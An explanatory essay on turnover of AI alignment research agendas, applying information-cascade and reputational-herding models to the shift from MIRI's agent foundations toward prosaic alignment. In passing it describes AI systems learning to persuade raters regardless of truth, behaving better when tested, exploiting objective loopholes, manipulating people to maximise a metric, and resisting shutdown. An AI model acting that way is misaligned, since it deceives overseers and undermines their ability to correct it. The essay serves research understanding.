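# Research agenda turnover in AI alignment: evidence-driven updating or fashion?

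## What is a research agenda in alignment, and what does it mean for one to be dropped?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems use their abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The field is young, and its leading ideas have changed quickly. Since the mid-2010s, much of its attention has moved from abstract mathematics about ideal reasoners to experiments on existing AI systems, then to a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and then to a tool called the sparse autoencoder, which has since lost some of that attention. Some people in the field attribute these shifts to researchers responding sensibly to results. Others suspect fashion, or think that easy work outlasts hard work.

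### Alignment and the systems it concerns

The definition above follows *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts. Whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's, society's) depends on the context. Developers set an objective and adjust the system until it scores well, but the objective may be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. If human raters reward convincing answers, for example, the system may learn to convince people whether or not it is right. Even with a good objective, a system can learn a goal that fits its training examples but produces unintended behavior in new situations. Testing does not reliably expose either fault. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as a problem of evidence of absence, because researchers have to justify confidence that a system will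 not do certain things, even under conditions nobody tried, and the system may behave better during tests.

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Researchers call the strengths of these connections weights. A picture or a sentence enters the network as numbers, and each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on until the last layer produces an output. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's mistakes over a very large number of examples. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and the later ones faces, without anyone programming them to. Developers can therefore read every weight in a network and still not know what it has learned, which is why a good part of alignment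 research consists of studying what happens inside networks.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to perform language tasks. Pre-training, on billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. A frontier model is one roughly as capable as the most advanced of its day, so which models qualify changes over time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations can make the models that alignment researchers most want to study.

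### The parts of an agenda

A research agenda is a set of problems, methods and reasons for expecting them to help, which several researchers pursue together. Arb Research (2025) sorted a year of work by agenda in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and acknowledged that the boundaries of an agenda are vague. Similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold one together. Anthropic's work on the circuits inside networks is a coherent programme, whereas the routine adjustment of models by company teams occupies more than 500 full-time staff, on Arb Research's rough estimate, and has no leader.

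An agenda has four parts, and Arb Research's website sets them out for one called pragmatic interpretability. The first is a problem, here a concrete safety question such as whether a model has hidden goals. The second is a set of methods, here the light tools of linear probes and steering. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one property, and steering means altering the activations to change what the model does. Researchers check these tools on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. The third part is the argument for why the work should help, called a theory of change. For this agenda, the argument is that such tools can soon yield usable monitoring of real systems. The fourth is a community, which here includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

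Any of these can change while the others stay the same. One example is agent foundations, mathematical research on what ideal reasoning, decision-making and goals are. According to *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a means of building a safe AI from scratch. The researcher now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people will build anyway, which is a different theory of change for much the same mathematics. The community has also changed. MIRI no longer leads this work, but a group called Dovetail pursues it and newcomers can still train in it.

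RLHF is an example of a method that outlasted its original purpose. Alignment researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments, and linked it to a larger plan for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. It then became a standard way of making commercial language models follow instructions. How much it contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed, but the technique's spread clearly did not depend on that plan.

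Problems are the most durable part of an agenda. Arb Research's website also groups agendas by the difficulty they address, linking 24 to specifying human values and six to corrigibility, the property of accepting shutdown or correction. If one of the 24 ended, many people would still be working on the problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human overseer would believe, has persisted in a similar way. It drew the most attention as a theoretical puzzle. The review now lists work on decoding what a model "believes" from its activations as a branch of interpretability, under a slightly different name.

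Saying that researchers dropped an agenda can mean several things. They may have found its theory of change to be wrong. The best-known people may have left, or the name may have gone out of use while the work went on. Or the agenda may have stayed the same size while the field grew around it. Arb Research counted notable outputs for each agenda from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. It found 10 for agent foundations, nine for extracting latent knowledge and 44 for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Only red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to find their faults, had more than sparse coding, with 57. Yet Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly cut back its work on sparse autoencoders during the same period.

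Delay surely explains part of the gap, because a paper published in 2025 often reflects a choice made in 2024. The counts are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and a reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that three titles in the entry on its work were invented, although the links were correct. Still, a gap of 44 to nine is too wide for careless counting to explain. An agenda can therefore remain one of the busiest in the field after a leading team loses confidence in it.

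### Who does the work and how they choose topics

The best-resourced alignment groups are at the companies that build frontier models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their researchers have the closest access to those models. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) choose their research more freely but depend on donors. Academics need to publish in conferences and journals, where, as Navaie notes, the usual incentives favour novelty and rapid publication. Governments have also entered the field, most visibly through the UK AI Security Institute.

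Many newcomers enter the field through mentorship programmes, where they only partly choose their own topics. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest cohort, according to its *Summer 2026* announcement. It organises fellows into streams, each built around a mentor's research agenda. Some mentors assign a direction, while others offer several to choose from. In the biggest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying them out, and whoever pitched a project normally supervises it. Fellows can propose their own ideas, and the arrangement makes sense for someone with ten or twelve weeks and little experience. But it also means that when a senior researcher changes their mind, this affects what many other people work on. Nanda alone has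 worked with about 60 MATS fellows. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so early assignments may shape the field for years.

Money comes from a fairly small group of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the research non-profit's principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review. Some funders give through others, so a list of funders can overstate how many separate judgements lie behind the grants, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its tables may count the same money twice for the same reason. The field also has a shared intellectual background. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*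 (2025) traces much of its direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

Much of the argument over which agendas deserve support takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post essays and readers vote and comment. Outsiders can therefore follow disputes that in most sciences would stay in referees' reports. But the public record is incomplete, and some influential documents circulate only privately. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety*, who questioned 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, took on the project partly because many views existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

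### Why people call the field pre-paradigmatic

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who argued in 1962 that mature sciences work within paradigms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* defines a paradigm in the narrow sense as an exemplary piece of research that suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and gives a standard for judging the solutions. Before a science has a paradigm, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals, including procedures, theories and even metaphysics. This period ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it wins over the others' adherents.

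Alignment fits the first half of this description. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* calls both agent foundations and alignment as a whole pre-paradigmatic because researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on a cluster of problems. The 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* also showed more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might expect. MIRI staff were unavailable for interview, and including them would probably have widened the range of views.

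On Kuhn's account, mass defection from one school to another is how a young science is supposed to mature, so whether turnover is suspect depends on what triggers it. Kuhn's defectors respond to a solution that they recognise as solving their own problem. Alignment researchers often cannot agree on what such a solution would look like, because much of their dispute concerns systems more capable than any they can test. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) declared the hope of a healthy transition to a paradigm "basically dead". Later reviewers of his essay on LessWrong were split, and one replied that much of what he deplored was sensible attention to problems people can solve.

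### The three shifts in outline

Prosaic alignment, which displaced agent foundations, is research that assumes advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine learning methods. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary.

| Shift | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations to prosaic alignment | December 2014 | MIRI publishes a technical agenda for agent foundations |
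| | June 2016 | Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities publish a list of five safety problems in machine learning |
| | November 2016 | Paul Christiano makes the case for prosaic alignment |
| | December 2020 | MIRI reports that its newer research directions have largely failed |
| | January 2024 | MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of research |
| Into and out of ELK | December 2021 | ARC, led by Christiano, publishes its report on ELK |
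| | January–February 2022 | ARC runs a public prize for ELK proposals |
| | November 2022 | ARC publishes a first paper on "heuristic arguments", its next main line of work |
| Into and partly out of SAEs | September–October 2023 | Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, publish SAE results on small language models |
| | May 2024 | Anthropic applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| | March 2025 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports disappointing results and gives SAEs lower priority |

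### Three explanations, and why it matters which is right

One explanation for agenda turnover is evidence-driven updating, in which researchers changed what they worked on because results or events changed their estimate of the work's value. Another is herding, in which researchers followed others' choices more than their own evidence supported. A third is a selection effect, in which the make-up of the field changed through who stayed, found jobs and won funding, without anyone changing their mind.

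Insiders have offered versions of all three explanations. *What just happened?* credits Christiano's published arguments with much of the move to prosaic alignment, and judges that his predictions about how AI would develop have since proved correct. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* gives something closer to a herding account of the same period: when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Wentworth, who wrote the post, argues for selection. He imagines one newcomer who studies ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves, while another picks an easier topic, produces results, and keeps his funding. All three have probably operated together.

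The mixture matters a great deal in practice to an outsider deciding how far to trust the field's current consensus. If a hundred researchers each weighed the evidence and reached the same view, their agreement is strong evidence for it. If most of them followed five colleagues, their agreement is about as reliable as the judgement of those five. And if the doubters left or were never hired, agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the doubters were wrong.

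Alignment seems to have little of the replication that an outsider could ordinarily fall back on. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external attack on the central claim, and found none. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone. The true rate of such checks could be as high as about 28%, but even then most claims would be unchecked by anyone except the people who made them. Several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named a lack of independent thought as one of the field's mistakes.

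Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations, shows why this matters. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay otherwise critical of the field, called it probably the most broadly respected direction in alignment. It was also among the directions that most excited the 17 experts. Thirteen months after the last of those interviews, a leading interpretability team cut back on SAEs, by then the most prominent interpretability method. A funder or student who had relied on the experts' enthusiasm would have had good reason to ask how many of them had tested SAEs themselves.

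## How could an outsider tell updating from herding?

An outsider can see what researchers work on, but seldom what evidence each had when they chose it. Economists faced the same problem when studying investors, voters and diners, and in the early 1990s they described two ways sensible people can end up copying one another. Each produces patterns of behavior that differ somewhat from those of ordinary learning.

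### Copying because others may know something

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing, one after another, between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and picks A. The second person infers her tip from her choice and sees that it cancels his own, so he relies on the initial 51% and picks A too. He would have picked A whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips overwhelmingly favoured B.

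Everyone in this story acts reasonably. The second person does the best he can with what he knows, but the people behind him are worse off because they never learn about his tip. Banerjee shows that people in a large enough group might all agree, before knowing their place in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. He mentions academics who take up a "hot" topic as an example of this kind of influence.

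Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached much the same result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on her own evidence. They also apply the idea to science. They expect a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early advocates, because few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists cannot check the evidence for every major theory.

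A numerical example shows how much information a cascade loses. Suppose one of two research agendas is better, and each is equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Each researcher forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the impressions behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own impression.

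The first researcher follows her impression. The second follows his own too, because hers can at most cancel it out. Their choices therefore reveal both impressions. If the choices differ, the third researcher follows her own impression, as the first did. If they match and her own impression disagrees, she has to weigh two impressions against one. Copying the first two gives her a 70% chance of being right, so she copies them. The fourth researcher knows that she would have copied whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her choice and copies too, as does everyone after him.

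The first two are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With the remaining probability of 0.42, they disagree and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong agenda with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. This happens quickly whether the group is right or wrong, since the chance that ten people go by without a cascade is only about 1.3%.

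Copying helps each individual, who would be wrong 30% of the time alone. But if 101 researchers with the same impressions had voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand. A cascade of 101 people is only slightly more reliable than a vote among five. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

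Well-known people can make this worse. If everyone knows that the first person to choose is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second person defers to her at once, and every later choice then depends on her impression alone.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on very little evidence. Even after a thousand people have copied, one public finding as informative as a single person's private signal can make the next person consult her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that among 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time, about ten public findings along the way raise the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 98%.

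The same fragility can make a group change direction too often. In another of their examples, there was a 5% chance that the better option had changed, but a more than 9% chance that the crowd switched. A field in a cascade may abandon a good agenda just because people suspect that circumstances have changed.

### Copying to protect a reputation

In the second explanation, people herd to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information because employers are judging their ability. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager.

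The argument assumes, as *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) points out, that able people tend to receive similar signals because they all see part of the same truth, while less able people see unrelated noise. Disagreement between two managers therefore suggests that at least one of them is not very able. A manager who goes against an earlier investor and fails will look incompetent. If both make the same investment and fail, observers can conclude that something unpredictable misled two able people, and the two share the blame.

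Someone in a cascade copies the crowd because she thinks it is probably right, while someone protecting a reputation may copy a crowd she thinks is wrong. Publishing everyone's private evidence would therefore end a cascade but might do little about reputational herding, since people with contrary evidence would have a reason to keep quiet about it. Banerjee notes that reputational herding can also arise between two people, whereas in his own model two people always do as well as the circumstances allow.

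### Moving together because everyone saw the same evidence

People may also move together without copying each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, uses as its benchmark a group whose members see each other's signals as well as each other's choices. Such a group eventually settles on the right option, and from then on everyone behaves alike. If hundreds of researchers read the same negative result in one week and drop the technique the next, it may look like herding even though each is responding to evidence.

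Uniform behaviour is therefore poor evidence of herding. Variation between places can be better evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch discuss tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times the rate, and the only identifiable factor was local medical opinion. Strong public evidence would have pushed every region in the same direction.

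Shared evidence can also produce a weak consensus, because a hundred people who read the same experiment still have only one experiment. If it is right 70% of the time and nobody knows anything else, their unanimous conclusion is right 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the cascade in the worked example. An outsider therefore can't tell how far to trust a consensus just from whether the researchers behaved sensibly. Evidence-driven updating gives a strong consensus only if a reasonable amount of evidence went into it.

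### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known early test of cascades in 1997. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, a signal of which urn was in use that was right two times in three. Participants then guessed the urn in turn, knowing all the earlier guesses. When early guesses leaned clearly one way, cascades formed in most rounds. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) doubted that people were weighing the odds. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did.

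An observer who sees only choices cannot distinguish a cascade from people whose own evidence happens to agree. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this by eliciting participants' beliefs. Each participant's signal was a number between −10 and 10, and the task was to predict whether everyone's numbers would add up to more than zero. Before seeing her number, a participant named a cutoff, and the computer would record choice A if her number was above it and choice B if it was below. A cutoff of −10 meant she would choose A whatever her number was, so she was in a cascade. A cutoff of −4 meant she leaned towards A but would still choose B if her number was below −4.

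Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, used the same method with groups of eight. Some participants saw the previous person's choice, while others received that person's advice. In theory the two were equally informative, but participants followed advice much more readily than they copied choices, and did better as a result. This is relevant to alignment because many newcomers choose a topic after talking to a mentor, although if twenty of them follow the same mentor's advice, their choices reflect only one person's opinion.

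Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 of these experiments and found that people tend to copy too little. When following others would have earned them more, participants failed to do so in most cases. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, so the third researcher in the worked example, at 7 to 3, would only just have copied. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute Weizsäcker's method, so the size of this bias is uncertain. Still, these results are a reason not to assume herding whenever a field changes direction. They are weaker evidence about reputational herding, because the participants were paid for being right and had no careers at stake.

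Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied popularity in a much larger experiment, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads and developed separately. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who saw no download counts.

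In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among the independent listeners, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Salganik and colleagues add that within any one world, success would look predictable in retrospect. A research field has only one history, so nobody can check whether a popular agenda would have become popular again if that history were rerun.

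### What carries over to research fields

Researchers choose topics in sequence and can see what their colleagues have chosen, as the models require. But they also publish data and arguments, so later researchers can often see the evidence behind a choice. That should make lasting cascades less common in research than among diners. The size of the difference depends on whether researchers publish their failures and whether others read them. If a researcher tries a technique for two months, gets nowhere and moves to something else without reporting it, her colleagues can see that she switched but can't see the evidence that led her to.

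In cascade models, each person chooses once, but researchers learn from the work itself and can change course. They can also divide their time, and Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that cascades do not form when people can adjust their actions finely enough to reflect their own evidence. A laboratory with ten people on a project can cut that to seven, but a student offered a place on it must accept or decline. The cascade model therefore probably fits newcomers better than it fits the heads of large teams.

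In the models, a choice is also worth the same however many people make it. But a popular agenda may offer shared code, more collaborators and referees who understand the work, so joining it can make sense even for someone who learns nothing about its merits from its popularity. Crowding can make an agenda less attractive, because the easy discoveries are made first and people duplicate each other's work, a point developed in models of diversity in scientific communities. A researcher may therefore leave a good agenda because enough others are working on it.

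Perhaps the most important difference for alignment is that researchers wait longer to learn whether they were right. Laboratory participants found out at the end of each round. Alignment research is largely about systems that do not exist yet, so the public findings that would correct a mistaken cascade may be rare or hard to interpret.

### Five tests

Romano points out in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that outsiders to financial markets can hardly tell the causes of herding apart without data on private beliefs. Research leaves a better record than trading does, in papers, announcements, job moves, grants and public arguments. Evidence-driven updating, herding and selection effects would leave traces in different parts of that record, and the five tests below look for them.

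| Test | Evidence-driven updating | Herding | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: did evidence precede the exit? | Results or events come first, then people leave | Prominent people leave first, and any new result is small beside the response | Hiring, funding or departures from the field change first |
| Independence: did separate groups reach the conclusion from their own data? | Several groups find the same thing separately | Most groups rely on the same few people's judgement | Groups under the same incentives change alike, without new data |
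| Stated reasons: why did people leave, and what would bring them back? | People name a finding and a result that would reverse their view | People cite the direction of the field, or supply reasons afterwards | Few people report changing their minds |
| Equal standards: does the replacement face the test the old agenda failed? | Yes, and people drop it if it fails | Popularity counts in its favour | It has to produce papers, jobs and grants |
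| Treatment of holdouts: what happens to those who stay? | Colleagues answer their arguments and read their new results | Colleagues ignore them or think less of them for dissenting | They run out of money or posts without anyone refuting them |

An outsider can check whether researchers decided to leave an agenda before or after they learned of the result that supposedly persuaded them. If they decided before, the result cannot have been the reason. Job changes and team announcements are better evidence than papers of when people decided to move. This test is better at ruling out updating than at confirming it, because in an active field some disappointing result will precede almost any departure, and herding can also start with a genuine finding that persuades one influential person.

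Timing can also make updating look like herding. Researchers inside a company may abandon a method because of experiments they publish six months later, or never, so to an outsider they seem to leave before the evidence arrives. The size of the response is another clue. If most researchers leave an agenda after a modest result, they probably had little evidence for joining it and may have herded into it. The tests therefore need to cover arrivals as well as departures.

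How far to trust a consensus depends most directly on whether its members reached it independently. If each group is right 70% of the time on its own, two groups that agree independently are right 84% of the time, and three are right 93%. For this reason, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that a doctor giving a second opinion should perhaps not hear the first one. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that juniors could not simply follow their elders.

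Groups with their own data may still share a mistake if they used the same models, benchmark or faulty code. A group whose results contradict a better-known laboratory's announced conclusion may also decide not to publish, so published agreement can overstate real agreement. But a lack of repeated studies does not prove herding, because one careful experiment is sometimes so clear that few people want to spend months repeating it.

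Researchers' stated reasons for changing agendas are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to produce after the fact. Someone who left to follow colleagues or gain status has a strong incentive to cite a result, and may sincerely come to believe that it persuaded her. Asking what would bring her back is more revealing. If she left because a method failed at a particular task, she should be able to say what success at that task would look like, and should show some interest if it happens. Criteria that researchers wrote down before the results came in are even better evidence.

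"I moved because people I trust moved" may be an honest and rational reason to change agendas. The third researcher in the worked example could say this, and copying more than doubled her chance of being right. Her statement should lower an outsider's confidence in the consensus, because she added no evidence to it, but it is no reason to think badly of her. Experienced researchers may also have sound judgement that they cannot put into words.

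The equal-standards test checks whether the evidence against the old agenda was really the reason for leaving it. If a team drops a technique because a simple baseline beats it, the team should compare the next technique with the same baseline. If nobody makes that comparison, the failure may have been an excuse. But the two agendas may address different problems, so that a fair test of one is meaningless for the other. A six-month-old method may also deserve more patience than a ten-year-old one, so the fairest comparison is with what the old agenda had achieved at the same age.

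In Wentworth's account, selection can pass this test because everyone's work is judged by the same standard, whether it yields visible results. An outsider also has to ask whether that standard has much to do with making AI safe.

People who stay with an unpopular agenda are informative because they have resisted whatever moved the others. If the herding is a cascade, a well-informed person who goes against the crowd gives others new information, and rational colleagues should take notice. If people are herding to protect their reputations, the same dissent makes her look less able. Contempt for holdouts who present new evidence therefore suggests reputational herding.

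Silence toward a holdout is harder to interpret, because her colleagues may have answered her arguments years ago. She may have stayed because she is stubborn or because her skills suit nothing else. Generous treatment can also mislead, since a funder may renew a grant out of habit. But holdouts can be useful to a field without being right. The 2021 review describes a model in which overconfident people, who trust their own evidence too much, improve the choices of everyone after them, because their decisions still reveal what they privately know.

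## Why did agent foundations lose its lead to work on ordinary machine learning systems?

In 2014 few people worked full-time on aligning advanced AI, and MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, was one of the only groups with a technical plan. By 2024 MIRI had parted with the team that pursued the plan, and most alignment researchers were studying neural networks. In the intervening years, MIRI's mathematicians solved one of their main problems, other researchers made a strong case for working on something else, and language models improved faster than some people at MIRI had expected.

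### What the agenda proposed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that testing alone could not justify trusting a system smarter than its designers. It cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection, had to make an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A more intelligent system would find stranger shortcuts, so its designers would need to understand why it should behave well in situations they had never tested.

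Soares and Fallenstein wanted an understanding of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon provided for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that seemed open to immediate progress, that few others were studying, that were specifically relevant to alignment, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

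One of these was logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that follow from what you know but that you have not had time to work out. Another was decision theory, which they illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two will always choose alike, so the program should cooperate. Standard causal reasoning gets this wrong because it varies one player's choice while holding the other's fixed. A better theory would have to specify what else would change if a program did something it does not in fact do. It would also have to cover an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches it only 98% of the time.

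The agenda also covered an AI's trust in its successors. An AI that builds a smarter one cannot predict everything its successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter. An AI that relies on formal proof also cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same system by reasoning that its own methods are sound and the successor's are similar, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

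Their main test case for corrigibility was a shutdown button. The task is to write down preferences that make an AI shut down when somebody presses the button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. A penalty for deception does not obviously help, since the AI would still gain by misleading people in ways that the definition of deception missed. The other two topics were how an agent can model a world that contains it, and how it can learn human values.

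Six supporting papers accompanied MIRI's technical research agenda, according to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI began calling this agenda "agent foundations" only in 2016, when it needed to distinguish it from a newer agenda on machine learning.

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that people might build superintelligent systems without this theory, using methods that nobody properly understood. They thought it unlikely that anyone could align those systems. Much of the later disagreement over whether events refuted the agenda is about this prediction.

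### Logical uncertainty and what MIRI achieved

Ordinary probability theory deals well with a coin that nobody has looked at yet, but badly with whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. In standard logic, every statement implies a true one. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, she must be equally sure of that. She can never assign the probability of about 10% that would be sensible for someone who has not done the calculation.

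Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are simple programs that may each exploit a single pattern, while a slow background process produces proofs. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

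Suppose a statement trades at 30 cents and its denial at 50. A trader who buys one share of each for 80 cents is sure to collect $1, even without knowing what the statement means. A market that offered such trades forever would break the criterion, so the two prices must come to add up to $1. Or suppose shares in claims that some far-off digit of π is a 7 keep selling for 20 cents. A trader who sells them gains an average of 10 cents each, and the criterion forces the price down towards 10 cents. In both cases, prices adjust long before anyone can prove the individual claims.

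The market can price statements about itself, such as one that is true only if its own price today is below 50 cents. That statement would be worth a dollar if it were priced at 49 cents, but nothing at 50, because it would then be false. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required trades to change smoothly with prices, which guarantees that a balancing price exists. For this statement, that price ends up extremely close to 50 cents.

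MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016) recounts that the institute previously had one method for recognising patterns in what is provable and another for recognising statistical patterns, and that the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found a single criterion that achieved both, along with a well-behaved form of trust in one's own future beliefs. He and his colleagues proved that a computer program can meet it. This was clear progress on a problem the 2014 agenda had named.

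Garrabrant and colleagues described their logical induction algorithm as ultimately impractical. It is extremely slow, and most of its good properties appear only after a length of time that nobody can compute. It cannot direct its computation toward a chosen question such as Goldbach's conjecture. It is also not guaranteed to give reasonable answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Decision theory needs those answers, because a program that evaluates an action it will not take is evaluating something logically impossible. The twin prisoner's dilemma therefore remained an open problem.

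### The case for starting from machine learning

Some readers doubted from the start that theory could be developed so far ahead of practice. One commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive working system was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave people with that view something to work on. The paper, written by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined the subject as accidents in machine learning systems and described five problems. A system with the wrong objective may cause harmful side effects or exploit loopholes in its reward. People may be unable to check a system's work often enough. A system may also do damage while it explores, or fail in conditions unlike those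 of its training. An ordinary machine learning researcher could run an experiment on any of these problems with existing systems, which was not true of the Löbian obstacle.

Paul Christiano, one of the six, made the strategic argument in November 2016. He started from the possibility that people would build human-level AI by scaling up known methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance above 10%, pointing out that learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had repeatedly done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think.

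If that happened, he continued, nobody would know how to align the result. Reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, and a powerful enough system might do so by manipulating people and influencing governments. Developers could agree to tightly restrict such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

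He then argued that waiting to learn the details of future systems would not help much, because researchers can prepare for the most likely design. If that design has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient. He also expected that AI built partly on new ideas would still use many of today's techniques. If AI came soon, it would be more likely to resemble familiar systems, and each hour of alignment work would matter more, perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

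Christiano knew that several people at MIRI thought the task hopeless. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since one would have to rule out every possible approach, and that nobody had a nearly rigorous enough argument. He also argued that the work was worth doing even if the pessimists were right, because good evidence that they were would be extremely valuable. It would give AI developers a reason to change course and governments a reason to coordinate.

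I find little in this argument that depends on agent foundations having failed.

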